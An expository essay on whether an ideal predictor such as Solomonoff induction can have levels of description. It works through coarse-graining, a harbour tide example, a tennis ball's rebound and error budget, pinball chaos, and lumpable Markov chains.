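# Hierarchical and Flat Models of the World: Can an Ideal Predictor Have Levels of Description?

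## Levels of description and the ideal predictor

A hierarchical model of the world is a group of models that describe the same things in different amounts of detail. Someone can predict roughly how high a rubber ball will bounce off a hard floor from the height of the drop and one number for the ball's springiness, without knowing where any of its atoms are. Models of the Earth can differ much more in detail. Particle physics describes it as quarks, electrons and the forces between them, while plate tectonics describes it as a handful of large rigid plates, and some small ones, that drift a few centimetres a year over hotter, softer rock. A geologist can work out where Africa will be in ten million years without using particle physics.

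Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is the best-known formal ideal of prediction, and it has no such levels. Every hypothesis in it is a computer program that has to account for every observation. The geologist's model does not qualify as it stands, because it covers almost nothing of what a person sees in a day. The lack of levels may be a gap in the ideal, or people may need levels only because their brains are small and require shortcuts that an ideal predictor could do without.

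### Microstates and macrostates

A litre of air at room temperature and ordinary pressure holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Specifying the position and velocity of one molecule, treated as a point, takes six numbers, so specifying them all takes about 1.5 × 10²³. This complete specification is a *microstate*, and a model at this level of detail is a *low-level model*. A *high-level model* of the same air uses a few summary variables, in this case pressure, volume and temperature. A huge number of microstates share the same three values. A *macrostate* is a set of microstates that the high-level model treats as the same, and the *coarse-graining map* is the rule that assigns each microstate to its macrostate.

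In a smaller example, four numbered particles are in a box with two halves, and a microstate specifies only which half each particle is in. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 microstates. The high-level model records only how many particles are on the left, so the map sends the 16 microstates to five macrostates, which contain 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 of them. The microstate determines the count, but a count of two leaves six possible microstates.

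The definition does not require a coarse-graining map to be useful. For example, sorting the 16 microstates by whether particles 1 and 3 are in the same half is a valid map, though hardly anyone would have a use for it.

### What counts as a level

In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), Oppenheim and Putnam wanted to say precisely what it would mean for the sciences to be unified. They divided the world into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies. Things at each higher level are made of things from the level below, and each level has its own science, from particle physics at the bottom to social science at the top. The sciences would be unified if what happens at each higher level could be explained by the science of the level below.

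The sciences do not divide neatly into levels. Neuroscientists variously sequence proteins, record from single cells and scan whole brains, and many of their theories span molecules to behaviour. Large things also act directly on small ones, as when a planet's gravity holds molecules in an atmosphere. Part-whole relations are also a poor guide to level. List (2022) collects several objections in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, including Jaegwon Kim's remark that a slab of marble is not a higher-level entity than the smaller pieces of marble in it. A computer has both physical and computational properties, so it does not belong to a single level.

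List defines levels of description without reference to parts and wholes. A level is a way of sorting a set of possibilities, such as all the ways the world might be, into groups whose members cannot be distinguished using a given set of concepts. One level is higher than another when its sorting is strictly coarser. (The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who called the sortings "subject matters".) Some levels cannot be ranked against each other. Biology and geology, for example, may each be higher than physics while neither is higher than the other. Similarly, in the box of four particles, "How many are on the left?" and "Which half is particle 1 in?" are both coarser than the full microstate, but neither is coarser than the other, because the answer to one does not always determine the answer to the other. By contrast, "Are more than two on the left?" is strictly coarser than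 the count.

List also considers levels as languages. One level then reduces to another if a translation turns each sentence of the first into an equivalent sentence of the second and preserves the logical relations between sentences. This requires much more than a coarse-graining map, and List notes that philosophers dispute whether even chemistry reduces to physics in this sense. For prediction, a coarse-graining map is enough, and it leaves open whether levels belong to the world or only to descriptions of it.

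### Grain and generality

"Hierarchical" has another common meaning, easily confused with the one above. *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories* (Henderson, Goodman and colleagues, 2010) arranges theories by how general they are. Its simplest example is fitting a curve to data. The bottom level contains particular curves, such as y = 2x + 3. The next level contains families of curves, such as those with no power of x higher than the first and those with none higher than the second. The level above that is the choice between polynomials and sums of waves. Each family determines which curves are candidates and how probable each is before the data come in, so evidence about particular curves is also evidence about families.

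These are levels of generality, whereas the gas has levels of grain. A straight line with unknown slope is a less specific claim than a line with a given slope, but both are about the same x and y. Pressure is a different quantity from the position of a molecule, and it can have laws of its own. The families of curves in the model of Henderson and colleagues are also rivals, because giving probability to one takes it from the others, whereas particle physics and plate tectonics are not rivals. Generality and grain can vary independently. That pressure times volume is proportional to temperature is a fairly specific law at coarse grain, and that molecules exert forces which depend only on distance is a general claim at fine grain. The blog post *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* contrasts the hierarchical approach with Solomonoff induction on how to justify a preference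 for simple theories. Its hierarchy is one of generality, so justifying that preference would not settle anything about grain.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction takes a string of observations, coded as 0s and 1s, and returns a probability for the next bit. Almost any observations can be coded this way. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue on a website of mathematical explanations, gives the example of a robot's webcam that records sixty frames a second. At 1920 by 1080 pixels and 32 bits per pixel, each frame is about 66 million bits, and the frames are joined end to end into one long string.

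The hypotheses are all the programs for some fixed universal computer, an idealised machine with unlimited memory that can run any program. A program of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that 2⁻ⁿ is the chance of writing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. If every string of bits counted as a program, the weights would add up to more than one. Arbital gives the example of the strings "0", "1" and "01", whose weights add up to 1.25. The usual remedy is to allow no program that begins with another complete program.

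In the simplest version each program prints a definite string. A program stays in as long as its output agrees with the observations, and drops out at the first mismatch. If x is the string so far, its probability is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where each program counts once, without useless padding at its end. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x1 and x0 are the string x with a 1 or a 0 added.

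A second version lets hypotheses assign probabilities instead of predicting definite bits. Each hypothesis's weight is multiplied by the probability it assigned to the actual observation, so a hypothesis is eliminated only if that probability was zero. Suppose, as in an example from Arbital, that a barrel yields a green ball and then a white one. If the barrel has an unknown proportion of green balls, with every proportion equally likely, the probability of this result is 1/6. If it started with ten balls of each colour, the probability is 10/20 × 10/19 = 5/19. (Arbital prints 9/19 for the second draw, but ten white balls remain among the nineteen.) If the colours alternate, the probability is 1/2. With starting weights of 3, 2 and 1, the new weights are 0.50, 0.53 and 0.50, so the alternation hypothesis now has the same weight as the first, having started with a third of it.

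Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two versions give the same probabilities for strings, up to a constant factor, because a hypothesis that involves chance amounts to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones.

No computer could carry this out. The sum has infinitely many terms, and there is no general method for telling whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print anything. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that approach M(x) from below. But a prediction is a ratio of two such sums, and as both estimates rise, their ratio can move either way, so nobody can tell how close the current prediction is to the true value.

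A cleverer method would not help either, because no computable rule can converge on the right predictions for every sequence that a program can generate. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short proof in *Solomonoff Induction*. Given any computable rule, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the rule gives a probability of one half or less. Because the rule is computable, a program can generate this sequence, but the rule never converges on the right predictions for it.

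Whether a coarse model counts as simple may also depend on the choice of computer, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Sterkenburg notes that the probabilities two machines assign to the same string can differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that a "natural" machine would have no such extreme biases, though they concede that nobody has rigorously defined "natural".

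### Three programs and a tide

Suppose that someone looks at a harbour at regular intervals and writes down two bits each time. The first is 0 for low tide and 1 for high tide. The second is 0 if a certain floating cork is to the left of the pier and 1 if it is to the right. The record runs 00, 10, 01, 11 and then repeats. Three programs compete, with invented lengths that are far too short to be realistic:

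| Program | Length | Tide | Cork | Share at start | After 4 looks | After 10 looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 12 bits | alternates | left, left, right, right, repeating | 2.4% | 61.5% | 99.2% |
| Coarse | 9 bits | alternates | coin flip | 19.5% | 30.8% | 0.8% |
| Random | 7 bits | coin flip | coin flip | 78.0% | 7.7% | 0.003% |

The fine, coarse and random programs start with weights in the ratio 1 : 8 : 32. At each look, they give probabilities of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 to what happens. After four looks, their weights are 1, 8/16 and 32/256, or 8 : 4 : 1.

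A human reader can see that the coarse program summarises the fine one, because the two always agree about the tide if we ignore the cork. The definition doesn't include this relation, and the calculation used only lengths and probabilities. Suppose we replace the coarse program with another 9-bit program that treats the tide as a coin flip and has the cork go left, left, right, right and then stay on the right. After four looks, this program has given the record the same probability, 1/16, so the weights are again 8 : 4 : 1, even though it contradicts the fine program at the next look and doesn't summarise it.

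The coarse program was right about the tide all ten times but ended with less than one per cent of the weight. It lost the weight because it used a coin flip for the cork, which it needed only because a hypothesis has to cover every bit. List observes that a high-level world looks like a partial world from a lower level, though it settles every fact at its own level. Solomonoff induction scores hypotheses only at the lower level, so a high-level model has to fill in the missing detail somehow before it can compete.

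A predictor of this kind is a *flat predictor*. Each of its hypotheses gives probabilities for all observations, and no hypothesis is at a higher level than another. Solomonoff induction is the most general example, but flat hypothesis spaces are common. In the usual Bayesian picture in the philosophy of science, theories gain and lose probability as evidence arrives. Henderson and colleagues describe this picture as "an unstructured hypothesis space of mutually exclusive alternatives".

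### Three questions about a flat predictor

Whether the lack of levels matters depends on what one wants from the predictor, and there are three things one might want.

1. Can a flat predictor predict as well as a high-level model?
2. Does it contain the high-level model in a form that someone could use?
3. Does it explain why the coarse prediction is justified?

In the harbour, the mixture of all three programs does predict the tide well. After ten looks, it gives the correct next tide a probability of more than 99.99 per cent, because the fine program includes the tide's pattern as well as the cork's. Little else would matter to Rathmanner and Hutter, who argue that from what they call a purely utilitarian point of view, models have no importance in themselves and only predictions help people make good decisions.

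The mixture does not present what it contains in a usable form. To get a tide table from it, someone would have to know which of its programs to read, or how to remove the cork from the fine one, and the weights don't help with either. Arbital's dialogue comes close to this point. Ashley, the sceptic, observes that she builds her explanations from modular parts and does not just add lines to one big program. Blaine, the defender, replies that the mixture already includes a copy of her, with all her thoughts. Ashley answers that good reasoning inside the programs is not the same as good reasoning in the system that weighs them, and Blaine grants that Solomonoff induction may lead to good epistemology without being all of it. Ashley later adds that when she reasons from the laws of physics up to molecules, cells and the Earth, she is not building one big program that reproduces her observations.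 Blaine allows that this difference might matter, but still holds that Solomonoff induction is the best formal epistemology so far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of artificial agents, takes the need for usable models seriously because an agent that is part of the world cannot hold a model of every detail of it. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* lists high-level models and multi-level models among the problems that such an agent raises.

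Justification also requires knowing why a detail can be left out. A person could own the tide table, find it correct every time and still not know why it was safe to leave out the cork. It was safe because, in the fine program, the next tide depends only on the last tide, not on where the cork is. A reader can learn this from the program's code, but not from its length, its weight or the probabilities it gives.

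## Working out a coarse prediction and its margin of error: the bouncing ball

The high-level model of a bouncing ball consists of two numbers and a line of algebra. It is simple enough for us to check each step that justifies leaving out the atoms, and to work out how wrong the prediction could be.

### From drop height to rebound height

Suppose that a ball falls from a height h onto a hard floor, and ignore the air for now. If the ball has mass m and gravity accelerates it at a rate g, it loses potential energy mgh on the way down and gains kinetic energy ½mv², where v is its speed on impact. So v² = 2gh. The ball leaves the floor at a lower speed, ev, where e is the *coefficient of restitution*, the ratio of the speed just after impact to the speed just before. On the way up, kinetic energy turns back into potential energy, and the ball stops at a height of (ev)²/2g. Putting 2gh in place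 of v² gives

rebound height = e² × drop height.

The mass and the strength of gravity cancel, so the model needs only h and e. It doesn't predict anything else, such as the sound of the bounce.

The International Tennis Federation (ITF) tests the rebound of tennis balls for tournament play. In the test (ITF, 2023), a ball falls 254 cm (100 inches) onto a smooth, rigid, heavy block, and both heights are measured from the bottom of the ball. ITF's *Rules of Tennis* (2026) require medium-speed and slow-speed balls to rebound to between 135 and 147 cm, fast balls to between 138 and 151 cm, and a type meant for high altitude to between 122 and 135 cm. For a medium ball, e is therefore between √(135/254) = 0.729 and √(147/254) = 0.761. With the middle value, 0.745, the formula gives a rebound of 0.555 × 254 = 141 cm.

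Because the formula squares e, it doubles any small relative error in e. If the true value is 1% above 0.745, the ball rises 1.01² = 1.0201 times as high, which is about 2%, or 2.8 cm, higher. A 1% error in the drop height causes only a 1% error in the rebound height.

There are three separate arguments for trusting the result. Past bounces support the value of e, thermodynamics supports an upper limit on the height, and statistics supports leaving out the motion of the atoms.

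### Past bounces

The value of e, 0.745, comes from watching balls bounce. The formula doesn't explain why e has that value. Someone who has seen a ball rebound to about 141 cm twenty times can expect about 141 cm next time. This is induction at the coarse level, since the evidence and the prediction are both about heights rather than atoms. The ITF approves brands of ball in the same way. It asks a manufacturer for 72 balls, tests 24 of them picked at random, and bases its approval on the results (ITF, 2025).

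Induction only supports predictions for conditions like those of the past cases. These conditions include the ball's age, so when the ITF decides whether to withdraw a brand's approval, it leaves out balls whose date codes show that they are more than 12 months old. They also include impact speed. *The fluctuation-dissipation relation holds for a macroscopic tracer in an active bath* (2024) reports that the measured e of a styrofoam ball fell from 0.79 at 68 cm/s to 0.74 at 153 cm/s, speeds that a ball reaches after falling about 2.4 cm and 12 cm. Using the value of e from the shorter drop for the longer one would predict a rebound 14% too high, since (0.79/0.74)² = 1.14.

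Those measurements needed only a microphone. A ball that leaves the floor at speed v lands again after a time 2v/g, so e is each interval between impacts divided by the interval before it.

Measurements of many bounces show that e varies slightly even at a fixed speed. Montaine, Heckel and colleagues (2011), in *The Coefficient of Restitution as a Fluctuating Quantity*, had a robot repeatedly drop a steel ball, 6 mm across, from 9 to 10 cm onto a hard plate. They collected about 220,000 values of e. The values scattered visibly, and the scatter grew as the ball slowed down. The frequencies fell off exponentially on each side of the peak, unlike a normal curve, with a longer tail on the low side.

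To find the cause, Montaine and colleagues simulated a ball with about a million tiny bumps on its surface, each roughly a thousandth of the ball's radius. The simulated values scattered in much the same way, whereas a perfectly smooth ball would have shown no scatter. When a ball lands on a bump, the push from the plate is slightly off-centre and turns some of the vertical motion into spin and sideways motion. A later bounce can turn some of it back. The coarse model leaves out spin, so e seems to vary at random to someone using it.

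How often large errors occur depends on the shape of the scatter. When the ITF tests balls already on the market, it limits how many may fail by assuming that their properties vary from ball to ball along a normal curve. The steel-ball experiment looked instead at how the bounces of one ball vary, but it is still a reason to check the data before using a normal curve to estimate how rare an unusual bounce is.

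### Energy and the upper limit

Conservation of energy does not by itself prevent a ball from bouncing higher than its starting point, though people often give it as the reason. *Super-elastic collisions in a thermally activated system* (2007) points out that a rebound faster than the impact would not violate it. The extra energy could come from the ball's heat. Cooling a tennis ball by one degree releases roughly 100 joules, while raising it by a metre takes only 0.57 joules, so that heat could throw the ball up well over 100 metres. This never happens because, by the second law of thermodynamics, heat does not turn back into bulk motion on its own.

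In *The coefficient of restitution does not exceed unity*, Tasaki derives the limit from the mechanics of the particles. The "ball" can be any collection of particles that hold together, in any shape, even a shell full of gas. Its interior starts in thermal equilibrium, and it hits a rigid wall. The proof shows that the ball's average momentum after the bounce can exceed its momentum before by little more than twice √(mkT), where m is the ball's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. For a ball of 57.7 g (the middle of the permitted range) at 20 °C, √(mkT) is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ kg m/s, while the momentum on impact is 0.41 kg m/s. A ball that gained the maximum momentum would rise about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ m above its starting point, a few times the width of an atom.

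This limit is useful to someone who has never seen the ball before, because it does not depend on the material or the details of the particles' motion. But it is loose, since the actual rebound is more than a metre below it and a lump of putty that does not bounce at all also satisfies it. Tasaki notes that e can exceed 1 when a ball hits a wall at an angle and the wall gives way locally. The limit also may not hold for a ball containing a compressed spring that the impact releases, because that ball does not start in equilibrium.

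The allowance for heat does matter for very small objects. In simulated collisions between two clusters of atoms, *Super-elastic collisions in a thermally activated system* found values of e above 1 when the clusters approached more slowly than the typical thermal speed of a single atom. *Origin of rebounds with a restitution coefficient larger than unity* (2012) reports a rebound of this kind in which one of the clusters cooled, and adds that the second law holds strictly only for an average over many microstates. In *Effect of Elastic Vibrations on Normal Head on Collisions of Isothermal Spheres* (2013), e varied as a sine wave with the phase of a sphere's vibration at the start. Predicting one of these bounces well requires knowing something about the microstate. According to Tasaki, a ball is macroscopic for this purpose because its momentum is large compared with √(mkT), not because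 it has many particles.

### How much the atoms' motion matters

To predict a rebound of 141 cm, rather than just an upper limit, we need almost all the microstates that fit the ball's macrostate to lead to nearly the same rebound. The macrostate includes the ball's mass, shape, material, temperature, height and lack of spin. The ball has more than 10²⁴ atoms in random thermal motion, and their effects on the bounce largely cancel. We can estimate the remaining effect.

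Let D be the energy that the bounce turns into heat inside the ball. Suppose that the interior starts in thermal equilibrium, so that a microstate with internal energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT). Suppose also that the impact squeezes the interior in the same way every time. A microstate that absorbs D ends with energy E + D. If we multiply its starting probability by exp(−D/kT), we get a number proportional to exp(−(E + D)/kT), which is the equilibrium probability of the microstate in which it ends. The laws of mechanics pair starting and ending microstates one to one, and they preserve the volume of any set of microstates. The products therefore add up to 1, which means that

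average of exp(−D/kT) = 1.

Tasaki uses the same steps to show that the chance of getting an energy X or more out of the interior is at most exp(−X/kT). (Christopher Jarzynski published a more general form of the equality in 1997.) If D follows a normal curve, the equality also determines how much it varies:

variance of D = 2kT × average of D.

A tennis ball that falls 254 cm and rises 141 cm loses 0.64 joules. At 20 °C, kT is 4.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the variance of D is 5.2 × 10⁻²¹ and its square root, the typical variation in D, is 7.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. Dividing by the ball's weight, 0.57 newtons, gives a variation in height of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of one atom.

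Both assumptions behind the 2kT rule are doubtful for a tennis ball. The impact does not squeeze the interior in exactly the same way each time, because the interior pushes back on the motion of the ball as a whole, which is why Tasaki needed a longer proof. The normal curve is reasonable for gentle, gradual changes, but a tennis ball loses over 40% of its energy, most of it in a few thousandths of a second. The result is therefore only a rough estimate, but even if it were 10,000 times too small, the scatter would be only about a thousandth of a millimetre.

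The estimate covers the thermal motion of atoms in a ball of a given shape, but not the bumps on the steel ball, which are tens of thousands of times wider than an atom. If the macrostate is just "a smooth steel ball", it includes balls with different bumps, or with the same bumps facing different ways, and their rebounds differ enough for a microphone to detect. So whether almost all microstates lead to nearly the same rebound depends on what the macrostate specifies.

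### What "almost all" assumes

Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many microstates both with and without the usual rebound, and counting them cannot show which group is larger. Saying that "almost all" microstates lead to the usual rebound is meaningful only if we have a way to assign probabilities to sets of microstates, which the laws of mechanics alone don't supply.

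In the main proof, Tasaki assigns probabilities to microstates in proportion to exp(−E/kT). In a second version, every microstate within a narrow band of energy is equally probable. The result is essentially the same, but both versions assume that nothing has singled out an unusual microstate.

For some microstates, the prediction fails badly. Suppose a ball falls from 254 cm in a vacuum, bounces off a perfectly rigid floor and rises to 141 cm. At the top, someone reverses the velocity of every particle in it. The laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, so the ball falls 141 cm, cools slightly as it hits the floor, and rises to 254 cm. Just before that fall, it had the same coarse description as any other slightly warm ball at 141 cm. The laws of mechanics allow such a rebound, and it is negligible only because Tasaki's assumption about probability makes its probability less than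 about exp(−10²⁰).

The assumption has to be justified by the ball's history. Tasaki argues that exp(−E/kT) is the right choice if the ball has been in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature and then leaves them without a disturbance. The tennis laboratory comes fairly close to meeting this condition. Before a test, the ITF keeps the balls in circulating air at 20 ± 2 °C for at least 24 hours to make results comparable. But this does not remove every effect of the ball's history. The rubber can take on a "set" between packaging and testing, so the laboratory first squeezes each ball nine times. To allow for this, a predictor could add a coarse variable, such as the time since the last squeeze, without needing to know about individual atoms.

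### An error budget

An error budget lists everything that could make the prediction wrong and estimates how much each item could change the answer. For each factor, we need its uncertainty and the *sensitivity*, which is how far the rebound moves when the factor changes by one unit. The product of the two is that factor's share of the error. For e, the sensitivity is 2 × 0.745 × 254 = 378 cm per unit, or 3.8 cm for each 0.01. This is a budget for a medium-speed tennis ball in the approval test:

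| Factor | Uncertainty | Effect on rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Which approved ball it is | e from 0.729 to 0.761 | ±6 cm |
| Wear from nine games | the most the rules allow | up to 4 cm |
| Spin or uneven contact | rebound up to 5° from vertical | up to 1.1 cm lower |
| Density of the air | ±3% | ±0.3 cm |
| Reading the scale | ±0.3 cm | ±0.3 cm |
| Drop height | ±0.3 cm | ±0.2 cm |
| Thermal motion of atoms | 2kT rule | about 0.00000001 cm |

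The limit on wear and the tolerances for the two scales come from ITF. The 5° figure is illustrative. A ball that leaves at that angle with its usual speed rises 0.8% less. The laboratory discards bounces that are far from vertical.

Air resistance needs more care because it always lowers the rebound. If we assume a drag coefficient of 0.55, which is plausible for a tennis ball, the reduction is about 12 cm. A ball that reaches 141 cm must then have left the block at about 0.775 of its impact speed, so the figure of 0.745 combines the effects of the impact and the air. This doesn't matter for drops from 254 cm, because the air lowers the rebound by about the same amount each time, and the only uncertainty left is the density of the air on the day. The error grows with longer drops. For a drop of 10 m, the simple formula gives a rebound of 5.5 m, while a calculation with air resistance gives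 about 4.5 m, even if the impact is just as springy at the higher speed.

Temperature is missing from the table because its sensitivity has to be measured. ITF's *Ball Approval Tests* (2019) gives only the direction of each effect: heat makes the rubber bounce higher, and humidity makes the felt heavier. Dropping the same ball at 15 °C and at 25 °C would fill in the row. If the rebound rose by, say, 5 cm, the sensitivity would be 0.5 cm per degree, and an uncertainty of 2 degrees would contribute 1 cm of uncertainty in the rebound. The approval test uses a rigid block, and ITF treats the energy returned by a bounce as a property of both the court surface and the ball, so a prediction for clay or grass needs its own value of e.

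Independent errors are rarely all in the same direction, so the usual method is to square them, add the squares and take the square root. If the errors could share a cause, it is safer to add them without squaring. Suppose someone has a new ball, knows its e to within 1%, and drops it at a steady temperature so that it bounces straight back up. The remaining errors are 2.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 cm, which combine to 2.8 cm if they are independent. A better value of e would improve the prediction, but a better drop tube or any amount of information about atoms would hardly help.

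### Pinball

The error budget works because small errors stay small. An error of 1 cm in the drop height becomes an error of 0.55 cm in the first rebound, whereas in pinball errors grow at every collision.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how fast the error grows. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and the ball bounces between them without losing speed. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d to one side. The ball then hits the disk at a point where the angle of the surface differs by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this, so the ball's new direction is off by at least 2d/R. When the ball reaches the next disk, its path is off by at least 2Ld/R. Since 2L/R is 5, the error grows at least fivefold per collision.

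If d starts at 10⁻¹⁰ m, the width of an atom, then after 12 collisions it is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m = 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path leads to the middle of a disk, the other misses the disk. Two collisions later the error is about 60 cm, and the ball could be almost anywhere on the table.

Better measurement helps very little. A player who can measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it at the fourth collision. Measuring a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds only about eight more collisions. Heninger argues that nobody, however intelligent, can predict much further, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that measuring the position more precisely makes the velocity less certain, and the ball becomes unpredictable after a similar number of collisions.

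In this game, microstates that share a coarse description soon lead to different coarse outcomes, so the statistical argument for the bouncing ball doesn't apply, at least for predicting which disk the ball will hit next. Other questions about the same table have good coarse answers. In the idealised game, the ball's speed after 12 collisions is the same as at the start. Heninger also observes that professional players mostly catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at particular ramps, so that it stays away from the parts of the table where errors grow.

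### The ramp and the cup

A coarse prediction can also fail when errors don't grow. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes a workshop exercise in which a metal ball rolls down a toy-car track on a table and flies off the end. Participants have to say where to put a cup on the floor to catch the ball. They may measure whatever they like and try out parts of the run, but they get only one full run.

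One participant in their account, Alison, uses the textbook method. She assumes that all the potential energy the ball loses on the track becomes forward motion, which gives a speed of 3.4 m/s and a landing point 0.8 m from the table. Then she remembers that the ball also spins. A solid ball that rolls without slipping has 2/7 of its kinetic energy in its spin, so the landing point moves in to about 0.68 m, a shift larger than the width of most cups. Even with this correction, the ball misses the cup completely.

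The textbook formula is for a rigid track, but this one visibly bent under the ball. Alison had noticed the bending and left it out because it seemed too hard to calculate. johnswentworth and Lorell admit that they don't know whether it was the main cause. With an error budget, she would at least have seen that it could matter. If the cup is 8 cm across, the predicted landing point has to be right to within 4 cm in 68 cm, or about 6%. The distance is proportional to the speed, and the energy to the square of the speed, so she needed to know the energy to within about 12%. A soft plastic track could easily absorb that much.

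Robert, another participant, drops the ball in front of a camera and confirms that it falls as the standard equations predict. Then he films it rolling down the track, sees the track bend, and stops trying to calculate the effect of the bending. He uses the video frames to work out the ball's speed at the end of the track, calculates the landing point from that speed, and moves the cup half an inch further out on a hunch. The ball hits the back of the cup and knocks it over, which counts as a success. His method works because the track can affect the landing point only through the ball's velocity as it leaves, so measuring that velocity accounts for the bending, spin and friction without a theory of any of them.

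In the discussion below the post, johnswentworth puts the success rate at about 5 to 15% and says that half of those successes are basically luck. Of the four or so people who measured the speed from video, about half succeeded. These figures are from memory, and the numbers of people are small. But he says that the ball lands in the same place every time, so the landing point was predictable from coarse measurements. The textbook calculation failed because it left out a coarse factor that affected where the ball landed.

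### Question, range and tolerance

Whether a coarse prediction is justified depends on the question it answers, the range of conditions it covers and the error it allows. For the tennis ball, the question is how high its bottom will rise on the first bounce. The conditions are that a new medium-speed ball, kept at about 20 °C for a day, falls without spin from 254 cm onto a rigid block. The prediction is 141 cm, with an allowed error of 6 cm, and the evidence for it is very good within these limits.

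The justification can fail if any of the three changes. A drop from 10 m is outside the range. If the question is which disk the ball will hit next, coarse measurements are enough for only a few collisions. A tolerance of 1 mm would require knowing e to within about 0.04%, and the model might then have to include both the temperature of the room and the roughness of the surface. Even then, the thermal motion of the atoms would account for only about a ten-millionth of the permitted error.

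## Testing whether a high-level description can predict on its own

The formula for the tennis ball works because balls with the same drop height and springiness rebound to nearly the same height, whatever their atoms are doing. A general test for this property compares two ways of making a prediction. We can apply the low-level law to a microstate and then coarse-grain the result, or coarse-grain the microstate first and then apply the high-level law. A high-level description passes if both ways give the same macrostate from every starting microstate. Mathematicians then say that the two operations *commute*.

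If x is a microstate, T the low-level law, f the coarse-graining map and F the high-level law, the condition is

f(T(x)) = F(f(x)) for every x.

We can run the test without knowing F in advance. A suitable F exists exactly when microstates with the same macrostate always lead to the same next macrostate, because otherwise F would have to give two outputs for one input. A description therefore fails if even one pair of microstates shares a macrostate but leads to different next macrostates. If the condition holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, because each step gives F the correct macrostate for the next.

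In the harbour, the tide passes the test because high always follows low and low always follows high. The cork, which repeats the pattern left, left, right, right, fails because its current position doesn't determine its next one. When it is on the left, it stays there if the tide is low and moves right if the tide is high. Someone who watches only the cork can still predict it perfectly from its last two positions, so a description that fails the test may only need to include earlier states.

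A description is *closed* if its present state predicts its own future as well as the underlying microstate would. The tide's description is closed, unlike the cork's. The tennis ball's description is closed only to within a tolerance, so for real systems we usually have to ask how much its predictions differ from those made from the microstate.

### A chain with three states

When low-level laws involve chance, as many do, the two ways of predicting have to give the same probabilities instead of the same definite macrostate. The simplest case is a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state. Suppose a chain has the states a₁, a₂ and b, and we group a₁ and a₂ as A and leave b alone as B. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that this grouping is closed exactly when the probability of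 moving to b is the same from a₁ as from a₂.

If that probability is 0.1 from both, a system in A always has a 0.1 chance of leaving at the next step, no matter how long it has been in A or how often it has switched between a₁ and a₂. More generally, a chain is *lumpable* if any two microstates in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups.

Now suppose the system leaves A with probability 0.1 from a₁ and 0.3 from a₂, never switches between the two, and is equally likely to start in either. The chance of leaving at the first step is the average, 0.2. If the system stays, it is more likely to be in a₁, because a system in a₂ would more often have left. The probability of starting in a₁ and staying is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and for a₂ it is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. So a system that stays is in a₁ with probability 0.45/0.80 = 0.5625, and its chance of leaving at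 the next step is 0.5625 × 0.1 + 0.4375 × 0.3 = 0.1875.

| Steps already spent in A | Chance of being in a₁ | Chance of leaving next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.200 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.188 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.175 |
| 5 | 78% | 0.144 |
| 10 | 93% | 0.115 |

A high-level model with a fixed 0.2 chance of leaving A at each step is exactly right about the first step. But it gives a 10.7% chance (0.8¹⁰) of still being in A after ten steps, when the true figure is 18.8%. Testing a high-level model only on single steps from one kind of starting point can therefore miss a large error.

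We can also measure how much the model leaves out. At the start, someone who knows only that the system is in A has 0.722 bits of uncertainty about whether it will leave, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. Learning whether it is in a₁ or a₂ reduces this to 0.675 bits on average. The model therefore leaves out 0.047 bits of information about whether the system will leave, while a closed description would leave out none.

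Switching between a₁ and a₂ can hide the problem without removing it. Suppose the system is equally likely to be in a₁ or a₂ when it starts in A, and again whenever it stays in A or enters it. The chance of leaving A is then 0.2 at every step, and the past no longer helps someone who sees only A and B to predict the next step. The description still isn't closed, because someone who knew the microstate would give 0.1 or 0.3. The 0.2 also depends on the equal starting probabilities, since a system placed in a₁ has a 0.1 chance of leaving at the next step. A chain is *weakly* lumpable if the grouped version is memoryless for at least one set of starting probabilities, and *strongly* lumpable if it is memoryless for all of them, with the same probabilities of moving between groups.

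Knowing the low-level state can make the next high-level state certain even when the high-level record predicts it no better than chance. In an example from Rosas and colleagues, states 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, while states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If we group 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and start in each state equally often, the record of groups looks exactly like a series of fair coin flips. Yet the present state determines which group comes next. The lack of a pattern in a high-level record is therefore weak evidence that the low-level detail doesn't matter.

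### Cellular automata

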